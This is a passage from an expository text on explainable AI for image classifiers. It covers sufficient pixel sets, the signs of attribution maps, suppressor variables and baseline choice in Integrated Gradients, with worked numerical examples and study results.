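Some alternatives are still informative. In a photograph of a tennis player, MultEX found three separate sets that a ResNet50 labelled "racket". Two contained part of the racket, with a confidence of about 0.23 each, and the third was a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A method that returned only one set could easily have returned a piece of the racket and missed the shortcut from shorts to "racket".

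### Compositional and disjunctive networks

A minimal sufficient set shows which patches are enough together, but not how quickly the prediction weakens as patches are removed. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2024) measured this by counting partial sets, which are subsets of a minimal sufficient set that keep at least a given share of the full image's probability. If each patch in a minimal set of four contributes a quarter of the probability, ten of the fourteen smaller non-empty subsets keep at least half, whereas none do if the classifier needs all four patches.

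They call a network compositional if it has many such partial sets. Its confidence is roughly a sum of contributions from many patches, and losing one patch lowers that confidence only slightly. A disjunctive network reaches high confidence from a few patches and loses it quickly when one of them is removed, but several alternative combinations can produce it, much like an OR of small ANDs. Both kinds of network can cope with a partly hidden object, because a compositional network still uses the remaining patches and a disjunctive network may have another combination intact.

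The study covered 13 networks, mostly of similar size and accuracy, and the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images. It used the beam search described above with a width of 5, a 7 × 7 grid, the 90% threshold and a heavily blurred copy of each image as the baseline. The table gives per-image averages for some of the networks.

| Network | Type | Minimal sets | Patches per set | Partial sets keeping at least 50% |
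|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, transformer-like design | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

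Swin-T, a transformer, needed more patches for a confident prediction than the convolutional ResNet50-C2, but it kept half its confidence on about thirteen times as many partial sets. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, moved DeiT-S most of the way towards its convolutional teacher's behaviour. ConvNeXt-T doesn't fit either pattern neatly, since it has many small sets and thousands of partial ones.

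#### The effect of normalisation

ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, so the difference could not simply be due to convolution versus transformer attention. Jiang and colleagues changed parts of the design of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T and retrained them. Reducing the area of the picture that feeds into each unit cut the number of partial sets by about 40%. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation then cut it by a further 78% in both networks, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt-T and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin-T. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

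Normalisation layers rescale a network's internal activity to keep training stable. Layer normalisation rescales all the channels, which respond to different patterns, together, while batch normalisation rescales each one separately. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation therefore lets a few channels dominate the prediction, so that removing the patch that activates one of them does a lot of damage to the prediction. Their recordings fit this explanation, since the strongest channels stood out much more in the networks with batch normalisation.

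The ConvNeXt-T comparison is also the cleanest in the study because the two versions have minimal sets of nearly equal size. Raw counts can mislead when set sizes differ, since each additional patch in a set doubles the number of its subsets. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets and a set of six has 62, so part of Swin-T's lead over ResNet50-C2 comes from its larger sets. Both versions of ConvNeXt-T had 9.3 minimal sets per image, averaging 6.6 and 6.5 patches per set, but their numbers of partial sets still differed by a factor of almost five.

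#### How stable the contrast is

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues trained several of the networks three times from different random starting points, and the main differences remained. Changing the baseline had a larger effect. With plain grey instead of a blur, Swin-T's partial sets fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin-T therefore had 24 times as many as ResNet50 with the blur, but about six times as many with grey. Swin-T's minimal sets also shrank from 8.0 to 7.0 patches, which made them smaller than ResNet50's. The claim that transformers tolerate missing patches better holds with either baseline, but whether they need larger sets depends on the networks and baseline compared.

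The results also depend on the 50% level. If partial sets have to keep 80% of the confidence, DeiT-S has 72 sets per image, while a ResNet50 trained with modern methods has 194. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether either tendency is preferable. They suspect that compositional networks are harder to fool by altering a few local features, but they don't test this.

### Earlier evidence from BagNets

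In an older experiment, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images by only summing local evidence. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, they built networks called BagNets, which score each small square of the image separately for every class and average the scores to get the logits. A square's position and surroundings don't affect its contribution, so five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

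A BagNet using squares of 33 × 33 pixels, on images 224 pixels wide, had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images. Squares of 17 × 17 pixels were enough to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012. The evidence for "tench", a large fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

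A BagNet's success proves that adding up local evidence can solve much of ImageNet, but not that other networks work this way. Brendel and Bethge tested that separately. They masked a group $P$ of well-separated patches, first all together and then one at a time, and compared the two sides of

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus P) \;\approx\; \sum_{i \in P}\big[v(N) - v(N\setminus i)\big]$$

where $v$ is now the logit. In a BagNet, the two sides are equal if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they correlated strongly for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, so distant parts of the picture interacted little. The correlation was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. A correlation is a lenient test, because it would be perfect even if the joint effect were always exactly half the sum.

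This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who describe VGG-type networks as closer to logical rules than to sums. Both results can be right, because one concerns logits and the other probabilities. In the earlier example with additive logits, one region alone kept only 14% of the probability, so a test based on partial sets would count the pair as an AND. The experiments also masked different amounts of the image. Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of it, while a minimal set of seven or eight patches leaves about 85% masked. Part of the difference between compositional and disjunctive networks may therefore come from how steeply their probabilities rise with the evidence. Repeating the count of partial sets with logits would help test this.

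### Very small sufficient sets

When methods choose single pixels instead of patches, sufficient sets can become too sparse for people to recognise anything in them. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for "sufficient input subsets". Their basic method works in the opposite direction from beam search, starting with the full image and repeatedly masking the pixel whose loss lowers the model's confidence least. It also requires a fixed confidence, such as 99%, instead of a share of the model's confidence on the full image.

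On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of an image's pixels were enough on average for a network to reach 99% confidence. On ImageNet, using a faster version of the method, about 9% of the pixels were enough for an Inception network to reach 90% confidence, and these often lay near the image border. In a photograph of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table behind it. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that contain nothing meaningful to a person. Four people who saw only the selected 5% of each CIFAR-10 image named the right class 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

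Carter and colleagues tested whether a tiny set of sufficient pixels is just an artifact of how the network reacts to masked images. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels. A ResNet20 trained this way classified equally sparse test images with 92.5% accuracy, the same as a network trained and tested on full images. When the 5% was chosen at random, accuracy was 50%. They conclude that the selected pixels carry real statistical patterns of the dataset.

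Another explanation is possible, however, because a new network could learn from the arrangement of the selected pixels instead of their content. The pixels in each image, including the test images, were selected to support the original network's prediction, so their arrangement may reveal that prediction. Without retraining, one ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on pixels selected with it, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different starting point, reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. The sets therefore describe a particular trained network much better than they describe what identifies the object.

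Newer networks can keep the same prediction with even less of the image. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, requiring only that the top label stay the same. EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4% of the image on average, and the ConvNeXt-V2 networks needed between 5% and 8%. Three older Inception networks needed 23% to 25%. The sets for the best networks of different families also shared few pixels, with an average overlap of 0.14 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets).

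Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small sets may be a sign of overfitting. They also mention a more favourable explanation, that the larger networks cope better with the unnatural pictures that masking produces. The networks differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The size of a set also doesn't reliably indicate whether a prediction is wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that wrong predictions had slightly larger sets than correct ones, by 2.6% of the image. Carter and colleagues had earlier found that misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones. The two studies used different images and different definitions of sufficiency, and either difference could explain the conflict.

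### From masked images to natural ones

All these sets are sufficient against one particular baseline. Logical sufficiency is much stronger, because it requires the label to stay the same whatever the other pixels contain. Kelly and Chockler set out both definitions and show how easily a set can meet the first but not the second. They found a few pixels of a ladybug photograph that a ResNet50 labelled "ladybug". Adding between 10 and 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The full photograph was again labelled "ladybug".

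The example also violates the assumption that more visible pixels never lower the output, which Shitole and colleagues call reasonable. A list of minimal sets can represent the whole rule only if this assumption holds. If it fails, the list omits the combinations in which an added region cancels the effect of the others, which are the cases that need a NOT.

Kelly and Chockler therefore also look for complete sets, which are both sufficient and necessary. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, the complete set lay around the muzzle. When it was masked, the network changed its label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The muzzle therefore separated the two similar classes, while other regions also contained evidence for a monkey in general. On average across three networks and three image collections, about 4% of the picture was enough to produce the label, but about 53% was needed to match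 the original confidence. A small sufficient set can thus leave out most of what influences the output. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) still uses these definitions.

### From one image to a class

Jiang and colleagues warn that their results are trends over thousands of images. On a single picture, any of their networks may behave in either way, and on many pictures all of them rely on similar features. With 1,000 classes, 5,000 images also give only about five per class. Carter and colleagues found that the size of sufficient sets varied considerably from class to class, so averages can hide large differences. Even if Swin-T is compositional on average, it may or may not need both the snout and the collar to recognise a dog.

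To learn the rule for one class, one would collect minimal sufficient sets from many images of that class and match them by content, because the patch that shows a snout in one photograph may show grass in the next. For the pneumothorax detector, this would mean naming the regions in each set and counting how often the drain alone, the lung edge alone or only the two together were sufficient. If each was often sufficient alone, an OR would be the natural hypothesis. If only the pair was sufficient, the partial sets would help to tell an AND from a sum. X-rays of untreated patients would still be a separate test, because an X-ray with the drain blurred differs from one of a chest without a drain.

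## What a positive or negative score means

Each region in a minimal sufficient set helps keep the prediction, but attribution maps can also mark regions that lower a class's score. These regions are usually shown in blue, and supporting regions in red. If the map for the pneumothorax detector is blue over part of the lung, the tissue there may be evidence against the diagnosis. However, the negative score may mean only that the output would rise if those pixels were darker, or that the region supports a rival diagnosis more strongly than this one.

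### Gradient and contribution

The sign of a gradient shows whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the output. The sign of a contribution shows whether the pixel's actual value has raised the output compared with the baseline. The sign of an interaction is different from both. For example, a classifier with a single pixel might compute $f(x) = -x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the pixel's value is 0.2, the gradient is $-1$, so brightening the pixel would lower the output. But with a white baseline, the pixel's contribution is $f(0.2) - f(1) = 0.8$, which is positive because the pixel is darker than the baseline.

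| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of −x | −1 |
| Contribution against black | −0.2 − 0 | −0.2 |
| Contribution against mid-grey | −0.2 − (−0.5) | +0.3 |
| Contribution against white | −0.2 − (−1) | +0.8 |

The classifier favours dark pixels, and this one is dark but not black. Its contribution is therefore negative against a black baseline and positive against a white one, while the gradient is −1 in both cases because it doesn't depend on a baseline. The baseline can also change unintentionally. Many programs rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1 before the network receives them, which makes an all-zero baseline mid-grey instead of black.

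In a linear classifier, a pixel's contribution is the gradient times the pixel's value minus its baseline value. The contribution has the same sign as the gradient with a black baseline and the opposite sign with a white one, unless the pixel matches the baseline, in which case it is zero. This relationship is not guaranteed in deep networks. Ancona and colleagues tested how well the scores of random groups of pixels predicted the change in output when they replaced those pixels with zeros. On small networks, the scores matched the change closely for at least some group sizes, and removing negatively scored pixels raised the output. On Inception V3, a much larger network, the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of the change poorly.

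### Logit, probability or difference

The sign also depends on the output. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, score each patch by the logarithm of the class's probability with the patch divided by its probability without it. In a photograph of a snow leopard, the animal's face had positive scores for both "snow leopard" and "tiger". Invented logits show how one region can support a class and still favour its rival:

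| Output | Without the face | With the face | Score of the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "tiger" | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Logit of "snow leopard" | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| "Tiger" logit minus "snow leopard" logit | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Probability of "tiger", only these two classes | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| Probability of "tiger", plus a third class with a logit of 5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | +0.11 |

The face raises the "tiger" logit, but it raises the "snow leopard" logit more. With only two classes, the probability of "tiger" must then fall. With a third class, both cats can gain probability at its expense, which is how the face can support both in a network with 1,000 classes. For a small change in a pixel, the general rule is

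$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. Brightening the pixel raises the probability of class $c$ only if it raises that class's logit by more than the probability-weighted average over all classes.

A feature can therefore have a negative score on the probability scale solely because it raises another class's logit. Yi and colleagues show a photograph labelled "bell cote", a small housing for bells, in which a clock has a negative score for that class and supports "analog clock". Suppose the clock raised the "analog clock" logit from 1 to 5 and left the "bell cote" logit at 5. If these were the only classes, the probability of "bell cote" would fall from 0.98 to 0.50, although its logit had not changed. One needs the "bell cote"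 logit to find out whether clocks lower it, and the difference between the two logits to find out why one label beat the other.

Switching from probability to log probability or log-odds changes the size of a score but never its sign, because all three rise and fall together. But when the probability is close to 1, even the sign means little. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, removed parts of a photograph of two zebras. DenseNet's probability for "zebra" was 0.9805 on the full picture. Removing a head lowered it by 0.0094, while removing either of two pieces of the body raised it, by 0.0095 and 0.0068. Those two pieces therefore have negative scores, but this doesn't show that the network counts a striped body against "zebra", because the rest of the picture was enough to keep the probability high. Gu and Tresp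 found that using logits didn't always solve this problem.

### Why digits and photographs differ

MNIST digits are white strokes on black, so a classifier can treat a bright pixel in the right place as support for a digit. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) trained a linear classifier on these digits and multiplied each gradient by the pixel's value, which gives the pixel's contribution relative to a black pixel. On an image of a 3, nearly all the digit's pixels had positive scores for "3". On an image of a 6, most had negative scores for "1". The gradient and the contribution have the same sign on every stroke, and both are easy to interpret.

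*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. It reports that signed gradients suit MNIST but that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet photographs, and suggests this is because the same object can be lighter or darker than its surroundings. For example, a model's output might be the difference in brightness between a ball and its background, $|x_{\text{ball}} - x_{\text{background}}|$. The contributions below are calculated by replacing the ball and leaving the background unchanged.

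| Picture | Output | Gradient for the ball | Contribution against black | Contribution against the background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White ball (0.9) on dark background (0.1) | 0.8 | +1 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Dark ball (0.1) on bright background (0.9) | 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

The contrast is equally strong in both pictures, but the gradient changes sign with the colour of the ball. The contribution against a black baseline also changes sign, because a black ball would stand out even more against the bright background than the dark one does. Only the contribution against the background colour is positive in both pictures. Taking absolute gradients makes the two balls look alike, but the result no longer shows which pixels should be brighter and which should be darker.

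Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, keep the gradient's sign by drawing one map of the positive gradients and another of the negative. They blackened pixels in the order of the positive map, whitened them in the order of the negative map, and recorded how many images kept their original label. They summarised the results as areas under a curve, where lower values mean that labels changed sooner. For a pre-trained ConvNeXt on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, blackening gave 0.37 with the positive map and 0.49 with the usual absolute map. Whitening gave 0.37 with the negative map and 0.46 with the absolute one. The signed maps also gave lower values on the other networks and on CIFAR-10.

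Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test. Blackening a pixel with a negative gradient should raise the output, so a map of absolute gradient values mixes pixels whose changes have opposite effects. Still, the result shows that the gradient's sign, which strictly describes only tiny changes, can be informative when pixels become fully black or white, even in photographs.

Llorente and colleagues also tried maps that keep a pixel only if brightening it raises the predicted class's logit more than any other class's. In the blackening test, these maps never beat the simpler positive maps at predicting label changes. This surprised the researchers, because the label depends on which logit is highest. They suspect that pure black and white are too extreme as replacements.

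### Where the sign disappears

Many maps contain no negative scores at all. Grabska-Barwińska calls such a map a saliency map and reserves "attribution map" for one with signs, but most researchers use the two terms loosely. The sign can disappear at several points in the calculation:

| Method | What happens to the sign |
|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps | Each pixel shows the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels |
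| Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution | The backward pass through the network discards negative values at every ReLU |
| Grad-CAM | A ReLU at the end sets negative totals to zero |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | The method assumes that the image holds no negative evidence |
| Pooled heatmaps | Squaring or rectifying each colour channel's score comes before combining them |

Discarding negative values during the backward pass can also remove support for the class. If a region suppresses a unit that itself suppresses the class, the two negative effects combine into a positive one. Guided Backpropagation stops at the first negative value on the path back from the output, so this support never reaches the map. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes only regions whose total is negative, but a blank area in its map may be either irrelevant or evidence against the class.

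A method that keeps the sign can still mislead, because part of the output may come from the network's biases, which are constants added inside its layers. Suppose a hidden unit computes $h = 10 - x$ and the output is $10 - h$, which equals $x$. If $x = 2$, the unit's activity is 8, its contribution is −8 and the constant contributes +10. A map of that layer would show strong negative evidence, although the output equals the input. Grabska-Barwińska suspects that biases have a similar effect in ResNet-50. For a photograph of a gazelle with a class score of 18.3, the contributions at many layers added up to a negative number, and large areas of the maps were blue. After she removed the biases and retrained the network, every layer's contributions added up to the new class score of 20.2, and the maps matched the animal's position better.

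### Dual-Polarity Precision

If signs matter, a measure of map quality should take them into account. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, propose Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP) for images on which someone has outlined the object or the diseased area:

$$\mathrm{DPP} = \frac12\left(\frac{\text{positive scores inside the outline}}{\text{all positive scores}} + \frac{\text{negative scores outside the outline}}{\text{all negative scores}}\right)$$

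Both fractions use the total size of the scores. A map gets the maximum of 1 if all its positive scores lie inside the outline and all its negative scores lie outside it. If the scores are unrelated to the outline, and the outline covers a share $m$ of the picture, the fractions are about $m$ and $1 - m$, so DPP is about 0.5 whatever the size of the object.

Cedro and Chlebus tested eleven networks on three sets of images: X-rays of people with and without COVID-19, photographs of pets, and X-rays with and without pneumothorax. The averages for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP (which averages gradients over random baselines) were all between 0.495 and 0.504. The signs in these maps were therefore almost unrelated to the outlines, even for networks that classified nearly every image correctly. The highest value in the study was 0.614, for a method that swaps patches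 between images and measures how much performance drops.

Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so its DPP cannot exceed 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus give 0 as the baseline for such methods and describe Grad-CAM's values on pets as clearly higher. But a positive map spread evenly over the picture would already get $m/2$, which is a fairer comparison:

| Images | Average share inside the outline | DPP of an even positive map | DPP of Grad-CAM |
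|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | about 0.09 | 0.097–0.149 |
| Pets | 29.7% | about 0.15 | 0.155–0.225 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | about 0.007 | 0.007–0.010 |

By this standard, Grad-CAM did only a little better than an even map for most networks, and hardly better at all on pneumothorax.

A more basic problem is that negative scores can belong on the object, whereas DPP assumes they belong outside it. Yi and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an ox that the VGG19 network labelled "hartebeest", a kind of antelope. In the map for "ox", the face had positive scores and the horns had negative ones. All the hartebeests in the training images had horns, but not all the oxen did, so the horns were reasonable evidence against "ox". If a map of this photograph has positive scores only on the face and negative scores only on the horns, the two fractions are 1 and 0, and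 its DPP is 0.5, the same as for random signs. DPP is also unsuitable for the plain gradient, whose sign is not evidence for or against a class. A dark ball with a negative gradient would lower DPP even though the classifier recognises the ball.

DPP also depends on both the classifier and the map. If the pneumothorax detector relies on the chest drain, a faithful map must put positive scores on the drain, which lies outside the outlined air. A low DPP then indicates a problem with the detector, not the map. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that clinically relevant context may lie outside an outline. They tested only two-class tasks.

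One can test a negative score more directly by hiding the region and checking whether the output rises. Yi and colleagues did this on ImageNet with VGG19, and the average probability of the top class rose as they removed more negative evidence. To compute their maps, they replace a patch with plausible content that a second network generates from the surroundings. A negative score therefore means that the patch lowers the probability compared with what one would expect there, which is usually more meaningful than comparing it with a black patch.

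### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the class by itself but still affects the output, improving predictions by removing noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model still needs the patient's age to interpret the reading. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the target could play this role in images. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) also mentions background areas that reflect the lighting.

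Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study the simplest case:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = \text{signal}$$

Let $x_1$ be the brightness of an object and $x_2$ the brightness of the wall behind it, both measured from an average level of 0. The signal is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The noise is the lighting, which is also +1 or −1, and all four combinations of signal and noise are equally common. The contributions below are measured against a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same contributions because the rule is linear.

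| Signal | Lighting | Object $x_1$ | Wall $x_2$ | Output | Contribution of object | Contribution of wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The object alone is enough to identify the class in 75% of cases, because the class can only be guessed when the object's brightness is 0. The wall alone predicts the class no better than chance, but subtracting its brightness from the object's makes every prediction correct. In the second row, the wall receives all of the attribution.

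The wall's gradient is always −1, while its contribution is negative in bright light and positive in dim light. The wall supports neither class, so neither sign indicates a class. A reader who saw the negative weight might suspect a rule such as "bright object and not bright wall". Haufe and colleagues also describe a case in which the noise enters the first feature with a minus sign. The best rule is then $x_1 + x_2$, where the suppressor has a positive weight but still serves to cancel the noise.

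The weight can also be large. In a more general version, Wilming and colleagues let the noise in the two features be only partly correlated. The best linear rule then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5, as in their illustration, and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor.

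### Whether a suppressor deserves credit

Haufe and colleagues consider it a mistake to credit suppressors. They argue that, for the usual purposes of attribution, a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the true label. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all fail this standard. So does LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. People may therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a high score. For example, a hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex only to remove its influence from other features, but an attribution map would make the model look discriminatory.

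Removal tests don't expose the problem. Replacing the wall with zero leaves only the object and lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so the wall would still appear to matter. But Wilming and colleagues show that the Pattern method, proposed by Haufe and others in 2014, gives the suppressor no credit. It scores each feature by its covariance with the output over many examples, which gives 1 for the object and 0 for the wall. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models by fitting a linear model around one input and converting its weights in a similar way. On a synthetic benchmark, this method gave suppressors less credit than the other methods tested.

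The reply is that the classifier does use the wall. Repainting it would change the output, and a map that gave the wall a score of zero would hide this. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats both aims as legitimate and argues that the application should decide between them. The same choice arises with Shapley values. The interventional version replaces hidden features without regard to the visible ones, whereas the conditional version averages over cases that match the visible features. Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version for debugging and the conditional one for measuring how well features predict. They also report that Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional version for almost every use, while Aas and colleagues object that it tests models on combinations of features that never occur in the data.

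The conditional version only partly solves the problem. In the first row of the table, the object's brightness of 2 already determines the class, so the wall gets a score of 0. In the second row, the object's brightness of 0 leaves both classes equally likely until the wall is visible, so each feature gets ½. Haufe and colleagues therefore include conditional SHAP among the methods that credit suppressors.

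Much of the disagreement depends on which change one imagines. Turning up the lamp brightens the object and the wall together and leaves the output the same, while repainting the wall changes only $x_2$ and so changes the output. Repainting is the relevant case for describing the decision rule, so the wall's score is justified. The wall should get no score if the aim is to describe what distinguishes the two classes in the world. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they object that the scores don't reveal why the model uses them.

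This matters when a map highlights a possible shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can get a high score merely as a suppressor, and that a model that corrects for a suppressor doesn't necessarily perform worse on images without one. A model that relies on a shortcut is likely to fail on images that lack it. Attribution alone can't distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor, but the training data can help, because only a shortcut predicts the label by itself. If chest drains are much more common in X-rays with a pneumothorax than in those without, the drain is a potential shortcut. If an exposure marker is equally common in both groups but the detector still gives it weight, the detector may be using it to correct for brightness.

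## How absent features affect a prediction

A feature that is missing from an image can still affect the prediction. If the pneumothorax detector uses chest drains as evidence, the lack of a drain helps keep an untreated patient's score low, but a map of that patient's X-ray has no drain to highlight. A map can also be blank over a feature that is present, such as a dog's black nose, because its pixels match the baseline. Changing the baseline can give those pixels a score, but a missing feature has no pixels in the image, so detecting its influence usually takes a second image that contains it.

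### Pixels that match the baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, even if brightening it slightly would change the output a great deal. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the attribution map leaves out the black parts of the animal. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels very likely help the classifier recognise it. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for a skin-cancer classifier because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and the lesion would get almost no credit.

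Masking methods have the same blind spot. If region $i$ already looks like its replacement, masking it changes nothing, and

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) \quad \text{for every } S$$

The region's occlusion score, its Shapley value and all its interactions are then zero.

The method ignores absent features partly by design, since it should not give them credit. Sundararajan and colleagues chose black as the baseline because a black image contains no objects. They add that an image of noise also contains none but may give less clean edges. Their reasoning suits handwritten digits, where black is the background, better than photographs, where an object can be black.

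To compare the alternatives, suppose a classifier's output is the brightness of the background minus the brightness of a whale. The whale is black (0) and the background is white (1), so the output is 1.

| Baseline | Score of the whale | Score of the background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blurred copy, away from the outline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Farthest possible colour for each pixel | 1 | 1 | 2 |
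| Random brightness, averaged over many draws | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Every row satisfies completeness, so we can't use it to choose between them. A white baseline gives no credit to white pixels, just as a black baseline gives none to black pixels. Blurring removes detail, but the middle of a large black area stays black, so most of the credit goes to edges and fine texture. The farthest-colour baseline gives every pixel a score, but here it is a photographic negative in which the whale is still clearly visible, so the scores compare the whale with its negative instead of with an image that has no whale. Random colours avoid that problem, but any single draw will be close to some of the picture's pixels by chance and leave gaps in the map.

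*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses a method called Expected Gradients, which draws baselines from a set of real images and averages the results, so no colour automatically scores zero. The average takes more samples to converge. The scores also change in meaning, because each pixel is now compared with the pixels at the same position in other images. A black pixel in a corner that is black in most training images therefore still gets little credit.

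### No baseline is best for everything

One way to compare baselines is to remove the highest-scoring pixels in each map and see which map makes the output fall fastest, but this test requires its own replacement for the removed pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that maps with a blurred baseline did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, and it reached no conclusion about which baseline is best.

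Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that this circularity affects even a linear classifier. Integrated Gradients and occlusion rank the pixels optimally if the test sets pixels to zero, but the plain gradient does if the test adds uniform noise. On a ResNet50, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed depending on what replaced the removed pixels. None of the existing replacements the researchers tried both removed information and kept the image similar enough to the training data. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted some class when the replacement filled the whole image, so these baselines were not neutral to the network.

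Medical images add a further difficulty because the sign of a disease can be something missing. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. A baseline of zeros matches these low values, so the attribution score vanishes where the disease is. The paper also gives the example of a pneumothorax, which can appear as a missing lung boundary or missing contrast.

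The table compares Integrated Gradients maps with outlines of the diseased areas. It shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the strongest scores lie inside the outline.

| Baseline | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (black) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Ones (white) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Blurred | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Uniform noise | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
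| Training images, averaged | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The best standard baseline differs across the three sets of images. Geiger and colleagues propose a stricter condition called semantic missingness, which requires a baseline to give a neutral output for the disease, look like a plausible medical image, and stay close to the patient's own image. Generated healthy versions of each image came closest to this, and the best of them matched or beat every standard baseline on all three sets. Like Dual-Polarity Precision, this comparison assumes that the classifier relies on the outlined area.

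### Concepts missing from the image

Even a well-chosen baseline may not reveal the influence of something the picture doesn't contain. Some people write a 4 with an open top, and closing it with a horizontal bar makes it look like a 9. Suppose a classifier computes the logit for "4" as

$$f = \text{stem} - \text{top bar}$$

where each term is 1 if the stroke is present and 0 if not. A second classifier uses the stem alone. Against a blank image, the contributions of the stem and bar are:

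| Logit for "4" | On a clean 4 | On a 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stem − top bar | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Stem only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

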